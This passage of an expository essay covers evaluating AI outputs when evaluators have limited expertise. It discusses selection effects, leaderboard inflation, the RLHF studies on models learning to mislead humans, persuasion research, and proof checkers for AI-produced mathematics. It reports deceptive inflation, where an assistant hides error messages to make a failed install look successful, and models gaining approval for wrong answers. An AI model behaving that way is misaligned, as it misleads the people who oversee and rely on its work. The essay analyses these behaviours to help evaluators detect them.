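| By U alone | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| By U + P, with P unrelated to V | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| By U + P, with a correlation of −0.5 between P and V | 1.25 | −0.62 | 0.62 |

In both of the last two rows, the winning answer scores 2.50 points above average, so the evaluator can't tell from the scores how much of the gain is real. The evaluator would do better to ignore the proxy unless its correlation with V is above about 0.41.

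In the last row, the part the evaluator can't judge gets worse. This could easily happen if leaving out complications makes an answer more fluent. The hospital report, for instance, would be simpler and more convincing if it didn't mention how long sequencing takes.

The example also assumes that answers differ as much in substance as in style. If P had a standard deviation of 3 and the correlation were still −0.5, keeping the answer with the best score would lower quality by 0.28 points on average.

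Journals and funders also pick the best of many submissions, so the table applies to them too, and authors learn what reviewers like. But an applicant can't submit 16 versions of a proposal and let the panel keep its favourite. Training also makes a model's typical answer more like the earlier winners. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind such training, lists the question of when it is safe to optimise a proxy among the field's most important open problems.

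Selection can inflate scores even if evaluators have no gaps in their knowledge. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

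Several of these researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, but the test with identical copies is convincing regardless of who ran it. New votes on the winning version would remove the luck from its score, but not the effect of a preference for style, which the new voters would probably share. Authors who send a rejected paper to one journal after another also benefit from luck, but each attempt can take months.

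### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical theory of training models on the preferences of an evaluator who has incomplete information. The evaluator compares incomplete records of a model's work, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers the record that seems better. Training on these preferences maximises how good the work looks to the evaluator (J_obs) instead of how good it is (J).

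Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates the work, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate it. Then

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose the best possible model has a true value of 10 but the evaluator rates it 8, and another model has a true value of 7 but the evaluator rates it 9. Training on the evaluator's preferences favours the second model. The gap between rating and true value is −2 for the best model and +2 for the second. The second model's gap can be larger only if the evaluator overrates its work more than the best model's, underrates it less, or both.

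Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. In the second, which they call overjustification, a model sacrifices real value to make a better impression. They prove that, with unlimited feedback and no randomness in what the evaluator sees, at least one of the two must occur whenever training on appearances leads to a worse model than training on true value would.

Their examples involve an AI assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. In deceptive inflation, the assistant hides error messages so that a failed installation looks as though nothing went wrong. The assistant can also fill the log with unwanted detail, because an evaluator who sees no message might suspect that it skipped the task. This is called overjustification. In the hospital report, leaving out the wait for sequencing results would be similar to deceptive inflation. Ten extra pages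 on how thorough the genomics was could be similar to overjustification, if they took the place of something more useful.

The genomicist who reads the hospital report can see the economics section but can't judge it, so the theory applies only by analogy. The analogy seems fair, since a flaw that readers can't recognise affects their score no more than one they can't see. But the genomicist knows which pages were hard to judge, while someone reading an incomplete log may not know that anything is missing.

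Lang and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes correct for what evaluators miss, if the developer knows exactly what the evaluator would believe after seeing each record. In four simulated tests, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs did so three times, though the researchers attribute one of those results to luck.

If two outcomes always look the same to an evaluator, no amount of their feedback can show which one they would prefer if they knew the difference. If a genomicist rates sound and unsound economics equally, even a thousand of those ratings would not teach a model to do sound economics.

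### What happens when models train on approval

An early experiment with real evaluators seemed to confirm the danger. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. The rewards for answers came from two reward models, which predict how people would judge an output. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on judgments of similar answers. The rewards for programs came from two simple tests that resembled the checks people make.

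Then 45 people judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training barely changed the share of correct outputs, but people approved more of the outputs from after training. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
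|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' overall error rate rose in all three cases. In the second, it went from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's reward models never saw the texts that the questions were about. The model in training usually saw too little of the text to work out the answer. It therefore had little chance to earn a higher reward by being right, but it could earn one by sounding right. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, but the original paper does not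 mention it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first row of the table with a newer model that could reason step by step, and gave the full text to both that model and the reward model. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to shortened texts, the share stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the other two cases or the part with human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would still have approved more wrong answers.

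The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it is quite relevant to partly competent evaluators. A reward model that has never seen the text is in much the same position as a genomicist scoring the economics section. The second study suggests that training on an evaluator's scores isn't harmful in itself, because it made the model more accurate once the evaluator had the information to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

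Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the effect of selection alone. British adults talked with AI models set up to change their political opinions. In one version, a model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For open-weight models, this shifted opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

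This resembles the last row of the selection example, with accuracy as the part nobody scored. Replies with more factual claims of any kind were more persuasive, and the conditions that produced the most claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

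Selection added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike. That fits the example, since choosing among 16 identical answers gains nothing. Because the models were instructed to persuade, the study doesn't show that ordinary quality ratings would have the same side effect.

A developer could detect the problem by having a few specialists score outputs and never using their scores for training or selection. If the scores used in training rise and these specialists' scores don't, the model has probably become better at pleasing its evaluators without becoming better at the task. The specialists would need to know the fields that the other evaluators don't.

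### Authors with reputations at stake

A researcher who publishes a false result may lose colleagues' respect, so reviewers can usually assume that somebody tried to get the result right. An AI model has no career to damage, and its developer has a reputation but may not stake it on each output. OpenAI's November 2026 paper on matrix multiplication credits only the company, as Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

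Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI describes the collection that includes the matrix multiplication paper as "raw research data". OpenAI warns that results without a computer-checked proof may contain errors, and in October it withdrew three papers on algebraic geometry because of a sign error. Most mathematicians would probably be embarrassed to withdraw three papers in a month. OpenAI is helpfully open about the risk, but it leaves more of the checking to readers.

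One advantage of having no author is that a famous name can't sway the evaluator the way Vernon Smith's swayed reviewers of the finance paper. But journals can get much of the same benefit by hiding authors' names, and those authors still have a reason to be careful. On balance, the lack of an author makes AI outputs harder to evaluate, unless a person has to answer for them, as the STOC conference now requires.

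### Checking now instead of waiting

A grant proposal describes work not yet done, whereas many claims in AI answers can be checked now. The hospital could phone its laboratory and ask how long sequencing takes. Claims can also be checked on a scale no grant panel could match. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with a search engine to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of these, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

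This difference helps evaluators of AI outputs, at least with claims that belong to one field. It helps less with cross-field claims, because each fact behind the hospital's ten days of warning would pass a separate check. Some AI outputs are about the future too, such as untried research ideas and the savings the hospital report predicts.

### Questioning the model

Applicants to a funder may get one chance to answer reviewers' questions, but an evaluator can ask a model hundreds of questions in an afternoon. This helps when the answers are easy to check, as with the question of when the ten days of warning begin. Open-ended questioning is riskier, because an evaluator who keeps asking until an explanation satisfies them is choosing the best of many answers by their own score, as in the selection example.

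The conversation may also influence the evaluator more than the report did. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The models were being used to persuade people about politics, so the effect is probably weaker for an evaluator with a factual question. Still, it would be sensible for the evaluator to write down before the conversation which answers would change the verdict.

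Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators ask a model about things they couldn't observe. They note that this requires a way to find out what the model actually knows, which they call an unsolved problem.

### A much larger volume

Producing research can now cost less than reviewing it. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI put the cost of finding solutions to ten open problems at about $2,000. Paying specialists to read the ten papers closely would probably cost more.

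The same error rate does more harm when there are more reports to evaluate. Suppose 5% of reports contain a serious error and evaluators miss half of these errors. An organisation that receives 20 reports a month accepts a bad one every two months on average, while one that receives 1,000 a month accepts 25 every month.

But volume also makes errors easier to study. A mistake in one grant applicant's budget is little evidence about the next applicant, but a model that counts warning time from the wrong day in one report may well do so in others. A developer that finds the mistake once can search for it in all the reports. With thousands of reports, a developer can also measure how often each kind of error occurs, which a panel with 30 proposals can't do. Volume therefore partly helps those who want to improve the model, though it is mainly a disadvantage for people who have to approve each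 output.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In some parts of mathematics, evaluators no longer have to judge whether an output is correct, because a program such as Lean can check the proof. A formal proof spells out each step in a language the program can process, and the program tests whether every step follows from the rules. If every step does, the formal statement is true, regardless of who wrote the proof or how little of it the reader understands.

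A proof checker also makes selection harmless to correctness. Selection improves whatever the evaluator measures, and a proof checker measures correctness. A model can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that passes, because fluent writing doesn't help a false proof pass.

The standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are tables of numbers, takes about n³ operations. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true limit to be 2. In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved that the limit is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that means about a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the standard method and 100 million if the exponent were 2.

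The paper is 111 pages long and relies on several other new papers, so most reviewers would understand only part of it. But OpenAI also released a Lean proof of the exponent. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that an independent rebuild of that proof passed two separate checking programs.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Maier read this one and found it short and clear, but noticed that it covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's main theorem also allows division. Maier explains that this makes little difference to the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, methods can avoid division without increasing the exponent. However, the Lean proof does not cover the paper's exact lower bound for matrices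 of each size.

A reader who didn't know about Strassen's work couldn't tell whether the missing division mattered. The Lean proof reduces what a reader has to understand from 111 pages to a short file, but the reader still has to know the field.

### Correct but not yet understood

A proof checker can't distinguish an important result from a trivial one. On the way to its main theorem, OpenAI's model proved that deciding whether all the items in a list are different takes an amount of computation that grows faster than the list does. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, realised that this was the first result of its kind for Boolean circuits, a basic model of computation, and that it answered a question from the 1970s. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI's paper never drew attention to the result.

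OpenAI's Lean proof didn't state the result for Boolean circuits, although Go Check Yourself has since formalised the missing link. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated", so a reviewer who judged quality by how clear the writing was would have undervalued it.

Experts can also correct the opposite mistake of making too much of a result. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computing in 2009, and AI proved it in November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the proof rules out a kind of quantum speedup that most researchers didn't expect to exist, and that it doesn't change how to build quantum computers, contrary to claims on social media. To see this, a reader has to know what researchers in the field already believed, which isn't part of the proof.

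People can work on understanding an AI output later, as a separate task. OpenAI published its faster method for multiplying matrices on October 2, 2026, and by the end of the month the computer scientist Amir Shpilka had written *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier lists other researchers who found their own proofs or extended the result. A traditional reviewer has to check a proof and work out what it means at the same time, but if a computer does the checking, reviewers can concentrate on what the proof means.

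Very few AI reports are suitable for formal proof. A computer could confirm that if ten days of warning save money, and the wastewater gives ten days of warning, then the programme saves money. The hospital report would pass this test, but its conclusion is false because "warning" starts on different days in different sections.

The test would catch the mistake if someone had defined the two kinds of warning as different quantities, much as some software gives an error when you try to add metres to feet. But whoever wrote the definitions would first have to notice that there were two starting dates. And no proof could show that restrictions would cut transmission by 75%, because that depends on what people in the hospital do.
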